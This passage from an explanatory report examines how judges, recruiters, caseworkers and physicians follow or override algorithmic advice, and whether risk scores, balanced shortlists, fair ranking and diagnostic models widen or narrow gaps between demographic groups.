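where H is again the unaided gap. In the example, advice narrows the gap as long as the recruiter's adoption rate for favourable advice is less than 24 points higher for women than for men. If the rate were 16 points higher for men, the gap would disappear. Selective following can also create a gap from nothing. A recruiter who selected half of each group alone, but used advice as in the table, would end up selecting 60% of women and 40% of men.

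Ordinary disagreement can look like selective following. Suppose the recruiter adopts 60% of all advice, regardless of the candidate's gender, and otherwise decides as they would have alone. They will override 16% of the favourable recommendations about women and 24% of those about men, because they were less likely to select men without advice. A higher override rate for one group is evidence of selective following only if it exceeds what the person's unaided decisions would produce.

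### Laboratory experiments

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use risk scores for Black and white defendants. They asked 554 workers on Mechanical Turk to estimate the chance that defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Each worker assessed 25 defendants from a pool of 500 real defendants whom courts had released, so the researchers knew what had happened. The study paid workers $2, plus up to $2 more for accurate estimates.

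The researchers randomly chose which participants would also see a model's estimate. The model used age, type of offence and criminal record. It did not use race or gender, though participants could see both. It was well calibrated, meaning its estimates matched how often similar defendants broke the terms of release.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence on estimates for each defendant with a version of the weight of advice. They calculated it from the average estimates of participants who saw the score and those who did not, instead of from one person's first and second answers. They left out 112 defendants for whom the score and the unaided estimate were almost the same, because dividing by a tiny difference gives unreliable results.

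Scores that suggested a higher risk had 25.9% more influence on estimates for Black defendants than for white ones. This difference is relative, so an influence of 0.50 for white defendants would correspond to about 0.63 for Black defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score when the defendant was Black. A group-blind model thus led to more unequal estimates. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that false positive rates fell for both groups, while the disparate effect appeared among high-risk defendants.

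Participants saw only the profile and, in some cases, the score, so private information can't explain these results. However, the defendants were real people, so their race was correlated with their age and criminal record. Some of the difference in the score's influence may reflect how participants responded to those other facts.

Researchers in the Netherlands dealt with this problem by varying ethnicity experimentally. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so people may follow advice selectively regardless of its source.

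The Dutch researchers did not find the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with civil servants shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with bankers and recruiters also gave no consistent sign that advice strengthened the effect of people's own preferences.

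Advice can also widen a gap by changing what people pay attention to. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a risk score may make officials focus on reducing risk at the expense of other goals. Suppose a judge detains defendants whose risk exceeds 60%, who make up 20% of one group and 10% of another. If seeing scores makes the judge more cautious and the judge lowers the cut-off to 50%, the shares detained might rise to 40% and 25%. The gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 15, even though the judge trusts the scores equally for both groups.

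### Sentencing in Virginia

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk assessment that Virginia introduced in 2003, mainly to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from its advice. Departures linked to the first three went with more lenient sentences, while those for Black defendants went with longer ones. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises the racial result as harsher sentences for Black defendants than for others with the same risk score. Court records rarely contain everything a judge knew, which limits what such studies can show about the reasons for these departures.

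Comparing people with the same score has two weaknesses as a way to detect selective following. The first, which also arose in the recruitment example, is that it can pick up an existing bias that the advice didn't remove, rather than one the advice created. If judges already gave Black defendants longer sentences before the tool existed, they would depart from its advice in that direction even if they followed it equally for everyone.

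The second weakness is hidden information. Suppose a score recommends release for 100 defendants from each of two groups, and police reports describe aggravating circumstances in 20 cases from the first group and 10 from the second. A judge who detains those defendants and otherwise follows the score will override it for 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, despite applying the same rule to everyone. If the circumstances predict new offences, the judge may have improved on the score. But if police officers are quicker to describe the first group's behaviour as aggravated, the judge has passed on their bias. Someone who sees only the scores and decisions cannot distinguish either case from one in which the judge is hostile to the first group.

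In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, judges used such information with mixed success. A minority of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely than others to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. If one group is more likely to have such an address, this habit could widen the gap between groups even if no judge considers group membership.

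Judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants even when the tool gave them high scores, and Pruss notes that following the tool fully would have lengthened young people's sentences. Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones, so this leniency may have offset some of the harsher treatment of Black defendants. The net effect on the racial gap depends on how large each was.

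### Bail in Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a risk assessment before deciding on pretrial release. Green and Chen report that the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only to 35% and then fell back towards its earlier level.

The economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that the racial gap grew after the reform. Because this evidence includes a change over time, it is more informative about the effect of advice than a comparison of people with equal scores. However, the overrides could still reflect judges' private information about individual defendants.

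Part of the increase came from differences between judges, not from any judge treating two defendants differently. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), Albright found that individual judges overrode low- and moderate-risk recommendations more often for Black defendants, and that judges in counties with larger white populations followed the tool more.

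Differences in how much judges follow a tool can create a gap even when each judge treats both groups equally. Imagine one county with 900 white and 100 Black defendants and another with 500 of each, where judges in both counties release 40% of each group. A tool then recommends more releases. Judges in the first county raise their release rate to 60% for both groups, while those in the second ignore the tool. Across both counties, the release rate becomes 53% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants, a gap of almost 10 points. Getting judges in the second county to follow the tool as those in the first do would close the gap, but retraining individual judges to treat groups equally would not, because they already do.

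Green and Chen cite another analysis of the Kentucky reform that found no effect on racial disparities. The results may differ partly because of how the analyses treat counties. Researchers who compare defendants only within the same county will miss a gap that comes from counties adopting the tool at different rates.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner comparison. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. Court staff gave the judge the score if a case number ended in an even digit, so private information should have been similar, on average, in cases with and without the score.

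The next table uses their case counts to show how often judges required cash bail instead of a signed promise to return.

| Defendants | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |

The gender gap grew from about 5.5 points to 12, while the racial gap among men went from about 5 points to 3. Neither change is statistically significant. The 6.6-point increase in the gender gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The racial results are compatible with anything from a 10-point decrease in the gap to an increase of almost 8 points, so they are weak evidence that the score had no effect on racial disparity.

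Imai and colleagues also compared women and men with the same underlying risk. They divided defendants into those who would not offend even if released without bail, those whom some amount of bail would stop, and those who would offend regardless. Nobody can observe a person's category, so the researchers estimated it from the records. On this measure, the score significantly widened the gender gap when the outcome was a new violent crime, except among the safest defendants. Only 109 of the 1,891 cases involved a new violent crime, so the estimates are fragile.

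Hidden information is a problem for this analysis too, because it assumes that the records contain everything the judge used that also predicts behaviour. Judges also read a police officer's account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. Imai and colleagues checked how much this mattered by assuming that unrecorded facts created a correlation of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 between the judge's decisions and the defendant's risk. The results were broadly similar, but those for women became very uncertain at the higher correlations.

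With the score, judges seemed more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and harsher towards men only when they were risky. This looks like selective following, but the score might instead have recommended cash bail less often for women, who may have had shorter criminal records. In that case, judges could have widened the gap even if they followed the advice equally often for both groups. Random assignment shows whether the advice changed a disparity, but telling these explanations apart also requires comparing how often judges followed the same recommendation for women and for men.

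Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as a null result that holds across gender and race. That fairly describes its overall effect on decisions, but it is too strong for gender, because the preliminary analysis found some evidence of a wider gap.

### When overriding the model helps

People who follow advice unevenly may be correcting its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home.

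A software fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and the researchers could later calculate the correct ones. This gave them a rare way to test whether experienced workers notice errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but around 30% of the rest. They also investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that mark.

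The correct score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. Later outcomes give some further support for the workers' decisions. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to the family receiving services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers could tell these cases apart because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, including information that the faulty tool had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might do less well.

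The workers followed the tool in some cases and not others, but this produced no clear racial pattern. After the tool's introduction, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that should have had the mandatory mark, rates rose for both groups, a little more for white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the tool neither significantly reduced nor significantly worsened disparities. They compared periods before and after the tool was introduced, so other changes at the hotline could have hidden an effect.

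In a later study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% when workers made the decisions, but would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, as reported by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* According to Pruss, the workers described looking at the whole case and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations.

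The workers' adjustments may have helped Black children, but simple averaging could give the same numbers. If workers had no gap of their own and adopted 45% of the advice for both groups, they would reduce the model's gap of 20 to 9. Without the workers' unaided decisions, the comparison also cannot show whether the model reduced a disparity they would have produced on their own.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence from Maryland that whether people follow advice can depend on its direction. Court staff there sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but to discount those that were mistakenly high. If such mistakes were equally common for two groups, the judges' leniency would benefit both. A disparity would arise if judges were quicker to spot an excessive recommendation for one group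 than for the other.

### How much advice changes decisions at work

Selective following can do little harm where people hardly use the advice. In Pennsylvania, Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. Officials had removed so much from the tool in response to criticism that judges saw no risk score, only a note suggesting that they seek more information about some defendants. The state's early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing. Pruss's sample was small, and probably included more judges who knew about such tools than a random sample would have.

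Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far. In Virginia, the tool's influence declined over time. They also cite a 2024 review in which Lawson and colleagues examined 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools changed racial or ethnic disparities, but also few high-quality studies. Most of this research comes from the United States and covers a small number of tools, many of them simple scoring systems. The findings may not apply to more capable models, or to employers who put more pressure on staff to follow a model's advice.

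Lee and colleagues provide newer experimental evidence from outside the courts. They worked with a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions round. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data to score each applicant from 1 to 10, and they randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and for those applicants chance decided whether an officer saw the higher or the lower score.

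Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect could easily be zero. Lee and colleagues also found no significant effect in any demographic group they examined, including underrepresented minorities and applicants who were the first in their family to attend college.

The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. One point would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, because only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed were admitted. The comparison between groups is less precise because applicants from underrepresented minorities made up only about 15% of the total. This implies that the score's effect could differ between them and other applicants by almost two points without the experiment reliably detecting it.

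Every officer in the study saw some score, so the study cannot show what would have happened without advice. The officers may also have used the scores but discounted small differences between them. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and did not set a cut-off or recommend a decision. An employer who gives recruiters a clear yes or no might find that they follow the advice much more often, and would have more reason to check whether they follow it differently for different groups.

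## Do balanced shortlists and fair rankings lead to fairer choices?

Judges who are given a risk score still decide every case. But when a recruiter searches a large database of CVs, a model determines which candidates the recruiter sees and in what order. The recruiter can disregard the order but can't choose candidates the model leaves out.

Suppose that a share s of a group's candidates reach the shortlist, and that the recruiter picks a share h of those. The group's selection rate is then s × h, and the ratio of women's rate to men's is

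(s_women / s_men) × (h_women / h_men).

Suppose a shortlist includes 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, and the recruiter picks 40% of the women they see and 60% of the men. The recruiter chooses 8 women and 12 men, a ratio of 0.67, and the disparity comes entirely from their choices. A fair shortlist does not change this ratio unless seeing a different mix of candidates changes how the recruiter chooses. Under the averaging formula, by contrast, a recruiter who adopted half of a fair model's verdicts would have moved closer to equal treatment. The bias in a biased shortlist carries through in full, so with only 10 women and still 20 men on it, the ratio drops to 0.33.

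Whoever draws up the shortlist therefore has a lot of influence, with or without a model. In *Who Shortlists?*, Sarabi and Lehmann studied a multinational company where the share of women among new hires rose after shortlisting moved from hiring managers to human-resources departments.

The order of a list also affects who gets contacted. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) randomised the order of a company's search results and found that a professional's chance of being contacted fell steeply over the first few positions, then levelled off. The effect was smaller than the company had previously estimated from non-randomised data. In interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), recruiters suggested that they might lose interest as they go down a list, and one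 said that they expect the candidates near the top to be more relevant.

### How Det-Greedy reorders a list

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) presents Det-Greedy, the best-known fair ranking algorithm, developed for LinkedIn's recruiter search. Det-Greedy takes a ranked list of candidates and a target share p for each group. It aims to keep each group's count among the first k candidates between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up.

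The algorithm fills the list from the top. At each position, it checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it places that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it places the highest-scoring remaining candidate among all groups that have not reached their maximum. It never changes the order within a group.

The table shows these rules applied to ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. TaskRabbit ranked the three women fourth, seventh and tenth. The target is 42% women and 58% men.

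| Position | Minimum number of women so far | Candidate placed | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man | 0.8686 | Highest score |
| 2 | 0 | Man | 0.8590 | Highest score |
| 3 | 1 | Woman | 0.8485 | Women below minimum |
| 4 | 1 | Man | 0.8502 | Highest score |
| 5 | 2 | Woman | 0.8395 | Women below minimum |
| 6 | 2 | Man | 0.8481 | Highest score |
| 7 | 2 | Man | 0.8467 | Highest score |
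| 8 | 3 | Woman | 0.8339 | Women below minimum |
| 9 | 3 | Man | 0.8384 | No women left |
| 10 | 4 | Man | 0.8372 | No women left |

The women move up to third, fifth and eighth. The cost in relevance is small here because the scores are so close.

LinkedIn set the target for each search to the share of women and men among the candidates who matched it, so a search that matched few women would still show few. In 2018, it gave the reordered results to a random half of its recruiters for three weeks. The proportion of searches that met the minimums rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. Geyik and colleagues concluded that the reordering had not made the results less useful, but they did not report whether recruiters contacted more women or who was hired.

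An outside audit suggests that the top of LinkedIn's lists is no longer so balanced, and may never have been for some kinds of search. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, collected results for 78 searches. In the searches written for specific jobs, women were nearly always under-represented among roughly the first 25 candidates, but the gap was close to zero by about the 75th. Det-Greedy should have kept the number of women within one of the target at every position. LinkedIn may have changed its algorithm since 2019, or may calculate the target from candidates the auditors couldn't see. The auditors inferred gender from first names and used a cheaper version of the product, which hides people too far from the user's network. But the pattern also held in eight searches with almost no hidden candidates.

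### Changing the balance of a shortlist

Three years before their experiment with model recommendations, largely the same team tested how changing only the number of women on a slate affects people's choices. For *What You See Is What You Get?*, they wrote eight fictional profiles for each of 14 occupations and randomly assigned them women's and men's names. Crowd workers chose four of the eight to recommend to a friend. For each occupation, 100 workers saw a slate with two women, 100 saw four women and 100 saw six. Since the profiles were interchangeable, any consistent preference had to come from gender.

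With balanced slates, choices differed significantly from chance for obstetrician-gynaecologists (OB-GYNs), nannies, dermatologists and urologists, but not for ten other occupations, including plumbers, software engineers and orthopaedic surgeons. The table shows the first four occupations and two of the other ten.

| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Women selected | Men selected | Gap | Significant in the study's test |
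|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OB-GYN | 57% | 60% | 40% | +20 | Yes |
| Nanny | 94% | 58% | 42% | +16 | Yes |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 45% | 55% | −10 | Yes |
| Urologist | 9% | 47% | 53% | −6 | Yes |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5% | 47% | 53% | −6 | No |
| Administrative assistant | 72% | 54% | 46% | +8 | No |

Urologists and orthopaedic surgeons have the same gap but different test results. The test compared how many participants chose zero, one, two, three or four women with the numbers expected by chance. By chance, 1.4 people in 100 would choose no women. For urologists, six did, and they account for nearly all of the result. The preferences for female OB-GYNs and nannies are much more convincing than the other two, which depend heavily on a handful of participants.

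The paper describes balancing as correcting bias in the ten occupations, but in seven of them people also chose in proportion to the slate when it had two women or six, so there was no disparity to correct. Balancing the slate changed s, which raised women's share of the choices from a quarter to about half. That matters to an employer who wants to hire more women, but h was already even, and the chance that a woman on the slate would be chosen over an equally good man stayed the same.

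Changing the gender mix of the shortlist did not remove strong preferences. Women choosing an OB-GYN, for example, favoured female doctors whatever the mix. Other preferences appeared only when the shortlist was uneven. When six of the eight candidates were women, men chose female dermatologists and urologists less often than chance would predict, perhaps to restore a balance they found more natural. Tilting a shortlist to offset a preference may therefore lead people to choose against the group it favours, although the study made many such comparisons with small groups, so some of these results will be flukes.

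Women were 59% of first choices for OB-GYN, almost the same as their 60% of all four choices. First choices looked fairer than the full set, with no significant bias in any occupation, but the experiment had less chance of detecting the preference for women with one choice per person instead of four.

### Why equal shortlists may not produce equal hires

A balanced shortlist may not lead to balanced hiring, even if the person choosing has no bias, because real candidates are not interchangeable. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that the result depends on how closely the algorithm and the hiring manager agree about what makes a good candidate.

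Suppose 30 women and 70 men with the same range of ability apply for three jobs, and an algorithm shortlists the best five of each. The five women are the top 17% of women and the five men are the top 7% of men, so the shortlisted men have higher scores on average. If the manager ranks candidates exactly as the algorithm does, they will hire the same three people they would have picked from the full pool, and on average only 30% of the hires will be women. If the manager looks for something unrelated to the algorithm's score, the shortlisted women and men will seem equally good, and on average half of the hires will be women. Most real cases should fall in between.

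Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested this with simulations based on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms. Balanced shortlists made little difference for some types of job and more for others, mainly depending on how similar the screening model's criteria were to the hiring manager's. Balancing helped less when the criteria were similar, so an employer who trains a screening model to imitate its managers may get little from balancing the model's shortlists. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose an algorithm that shortlists candidates whom the manager would probably overlook but who are still competitive by the manager's criteria.

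### Changing the order of a list

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether Det-Greedy changes whom people choose. The 1,079 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each picked four of ten workers for three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. The candidates came from three real TaskRabbit lists, each with seven men and three women. One of these is the list in the Det-Greedy example. Participants saw each worker's completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability, and all ten candidates fitted on one screen.

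Each participant saw the lists in TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or Det-Greedy's order. In half of the six conditions, the researchers swapped every candidate's gender and changed nothing else, so three men took the women's profiles and positions. The instructions said that an algorithm had ranked the candidates using their full résumés, which gave participants a reason to trust the order.

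The table shows the share of all choices that went to the three women, or to the three men in the swapped version. A share of 30% means that women and men were chosen at equal rates.

| Job | Women, TaskRabbit order | Women, random order | Women, Det-Greedy | Men, TaskRabbit order | Men, random order | Men, Det-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% | 26.2% | 29.6% | 30.9% |
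| Event staffing | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% | 25.4% | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| Shopping | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% | 25.6% | 28.6% | 28.7% |

Det-Greedy helped the smaller group in every row, and its effect on first choices was larger. For moving assistance, women received 10% of first choices with TaskRabbit's order and 28% with Det-Greedy's. Only moving assistance had a substantial gap in selection rates before the reordering. For event staffing, women already received 30% of the choices, so the reordering made the results slightly favour them.

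Random order achieved more than half of Det-Greedy's improvement. Averaged over the three jobs, women received 27.2% of choices with TaskRabbit's order, 29.7% with a random order and 31.3% with Det-Greedy's. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing TaskRabbit's order, which had put women near the bottom. Unlike shuffling, Det-Greedy keeps most of the information about who is suitable.

The test may also have ranked women higher than its description suggests. Sühr and colleagues report a target of 42% women, which would put women third, fifth and eighth in all three lists. But the order they print puts women second, fourth and sixth, which is what the algorithm produces with a target of 50% or 58%.

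Candidates' profiles affected how much Det-Greedy's new order helped the women. In one list, the women were in the last three places but had similar records to the men, and their share of choices rose from about 18% to 24%. In another, where the men had completed many more tasks, the women's share rose from 18% to 22%. In the third, the women already received 46% of the choices because of their good records, and the new order raised their share by only about one percentage point.

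Sühr and colleagues conclude that employers' preferences dampened the effect for moving assistance. The averages only partly support this. Women gained more there (5 points) than in the other two jobs, but they started so far behind that they still ended with the lowest share. The swapped version is more informative because it compares women and men with the same records in the same positions. For moving assistance, men did better than women by 2.9 points with TaskRabbit's order and by 2.4 with Det-Greedy's. Women did better in the other two jobs, and their lead went from 4.5 points to 4.8 for event staffing and from 2.9 to 4.2 for shopping. Det-Greedy improved the position of whichever group was ranked low, but it left the preference between women and men about as large as before.

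The effect of fair ranking was most clearly weakened in the list where the smaller group had completed far fewer tasks. For moving assistance, Det-Greedy raised that group's share of choices by 2 percentage points when its members were women and by 8 when they were men. Only about 60 people made each set of choices, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some participants also had their own ideas of fairness. In a sample of written comments, about 12% said they had tried to balance women and men. A few described passing over one group for one job and making up for it in another. People like this will partly undo any ranking, fair or unfair, because they aim for a particular mix instead of following the order.

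### Recruiters who looked at the list first

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that professional recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months from April 2023. For each job, a model recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the list before searching the database, or skip it. Recruiters then contacted about 23 candidates per job on average.

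The researchers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected, so a ratio of 1 means equal selection rates.

| Candidates | Jobs | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top recommendations | All 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
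| – found on the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 37,070 | 0.876 |

If a recruiter contacted n candidates for a job, the "top recommendations" are the first n on the list. They show which candidates would have been contacted if the model had made the choice.

The model's recommendations were less even (0.699) than the recruiters' own choices (0.813). If the recruiters had simply blended the two, the result would have fallen between those figures. Instead it was 0.854, closer to equality than either. Peng and colleagues found the same puzzling pattern with paralegals, where the gap was smaller when people used the network's advice than when the people or the network decided alone.

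The improvement is small in absolute terms. If the database had equal numbers of women and men, women would make up 44.8% of the candidates contacted at a ratio of 0.813 and 46.1% at 0.854. That is about one more woman contacted for every three or four jobs. The improvement is also less certain than the paper suggests. The two ratios differ by 0.041, but the paper reports a difference of 0.063, which is the gap between 0.813 and the ratio of 0.876 for later searches.

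Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the list improved the recruiters' later searches. The breakdown seems to support this, since candidates found after checking the list were the most evenly balanced. But the same pattern could appear even if the list had no effect on whom recruiters contacted. Suppose a recruiter would contact the same 23 people either way, and the model's list happens to include several of the men. The recruiter contacts those men from the list, which leaves fewer men to find by searching. The later searches then look fairer and the choices from the list less fair, although the overall selection is the same. Only the total of 0.854 can show whether checking the list made a difference.

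Deliberate balancing also seems unlikely because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos, ages and genders. A recruiter who had contacted mostly men might have guessed so from job histories or gendered job titles, but would not have known for certain. Hiding these details also makes it less likely that the recruiters' own ratio of 0.813 reflects a direct preference for men. It could come from their search terms, the filters they used, or the kinds of jobs they were filling.

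A simpler explanation is that the checked jobs differed from the unchecked ones. Recruiters decided whether to check the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The ratio compares the candidates contacted with everyone in the database, not just those qualified for the job, so a vacancy for an electrician will usually lower it and one for a medical secretary will raise it. If women made up 40% of the people contacted for one kind of job and 50% for another, a 12-percentage-point higher share of the second kind among the checked jobs would account for the whole improvement.

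The model's recommendations suggest that the checked and skipped jobs did differ. The model produced a list for every job, whether or not the recruiter looked at it, so checking cannot have affected how many women it recommended. Yet its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the checked jobs and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 for the skipped ones. That difference of roughly 0.03 could account for most of the 0.041 difference between the recruiters' ratios. The same calculation for the full lists of 100 gives a difference of about 0.05. The comparison is only approximate, because recruiters may respond to a job's characteristics differently from the model, but it suggests that little of the difference between the recruiters' ratios has to be attributed to the list itself.

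Differences between recruiters explain only 2.7% of the variation in fairness between jobs. Time pressure may matter more. The candidates recruiters contacted were more evenly balanced than those they only viewed, whether or not they used the list. Jobindex also told recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. If recruiters skipped the list when they were in a hurry, the jobs where they used it would look fairer simply because those jobs got more attention.

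The recruiters seem to have offset some of the model's bias when they used its list. The candidates they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the model's top recommendations for the same jobs. This comparison does not depend on which jobs they chose to check. To find out whether the list also made their overall choices fairer, Jobindex would have to randomly show it for some jobs and withhold it for others.

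## Does fair assistance close gaps in accuracy as well as gaps in selection?

A recruiter may choose people from one group less often, while a doctor may diagnose one group less accurately. If a doctor recognises diseases less often on dark skin than on light skin, patients with dark skin get worse care, even if the doctor has no preference between the two groups. A model that is equally accurate for both groups can narrow or widen this gap in the doctor's accuracy.

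Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 40 of 100 patients with light skin and 30 of 100 with dark skin. A model correctly diagnoses half of each group, and is equally accurate whether the doctor is right or wrong. The model is therefore right about 30 of the 60 patients with light skin whom the doctor misdiagnoses, and 35 of the 70 with dark skin. If the doctor never gives up a correct diagnosis, the final accuracy in each group depends on how many of these correct suggestions the doctor adopts.

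| Correct suggestions adopted | Correct diagnoses, light skin | Correct diagnoses, dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 60% for both | 58 | 51 | 7 |
| 60% for light skin, 40% for dark skin | 58 | 44 | 14 |

If the doctor adopts the model's correct suggestions at the same rate for light and dark skin, the accuracy gap narrows, because the doctor makes more mistakes on dark skin and so the model has more to correct. But if the doctor adopts fewer than about 51% of the correct suggestions for dark skin, the gap widens. This selective following need not come from prejudice, since a doctor who doesn't know what a disease looks like on dark skin may reject the right answer.

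The gap can also widen when doctors adopt the model's answers at the same rate for both groups, if the model is right about the same patients as the doctor. Suppose the model's 50 correct answers for dark skin include all 30 that the doctor already had. The model then adds only 20 correct answers, and a doctor who adopts 60% of them gets 42 patients right, which leaves a gap of 16.

### Diagnosing skin disease from photographs

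Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. For each case, physicians saw a single photograph and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. If the model's suggestion differed from theirs, they could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. They learned the correct answer after every image.

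The model was a neural network trained on 31,219 images covering a range of skin tones. On the experiment's eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. To imitate a better future model, the researchers made a second version by replacing a random 65% of the network's mistakes with the right answer. That version was right for 82% of the images of dark skin and 84% of those of light skin. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one of the two versions.

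Without advice, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right for 27% of images and the primary-care physicians' for 14%. These rates are low partly because the physicians had one photograph, no patient to question and no list of answers to choose from. Both groups were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, dermatologists by 5 percentage points and primary-care physicians by 3. Both gaps are statistically significant.

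On the eight main diseases, the weaker model's advice raised dermatologists' accuracy from 27% to 36% and primary-care physicians' from 13% to 22%. It also widened the primary-care physicians' accuracy gap by 5 percentage points (p = 0.008), but Groh and colleagues found no significant increase for dermatologists.

Primary-care physicians still became more accurate on dark skin with the model, because their average gain of nine points outweighed the five-point difference. But patients with dark skin fell further behind other patients. A hospital that withheld the model to stop the gap from growing would leave both groups with worse diagnoses.

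### Why dermatologists may have responded differently

Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompted physicians to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that primary-care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Their survey gives this some support. Two-thirds of the primary-care physicians said they had not had enough training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients, compared with a third of the dermatologists. Without the model's advice, primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

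However, when the model was wrong, the accuracy of both kinds of physician fell by only about one percentage point, so wrong advice can explain little of the wider gap. The small drop does not show that primary-care physicians were good at spotting the model's errors, because they had few correct diagnoses to lose. The gap more likely widened because they failed to adopt correct suggestions for dark skin. Lyme disease, for example, typically causes a red or pink bull's-eye rash on light skin, but the rash may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A physician who knows only the red version could reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease.

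The difference between the two kinds of physician is uncertain. For the leading diagnosis, the change in the gap differed by 4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The evidence of a difference is stronger for the longer list of possible diagnoses, where the change differed by 8 points (p = 0.03).

### Would a more accurate model narrow the gap?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the earlier experiment, argue in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that the model's accuracy is the deciding factor. They report that the primary-care physicians' gap in that experiment grew with the weaker model but shrank with the stronger one.

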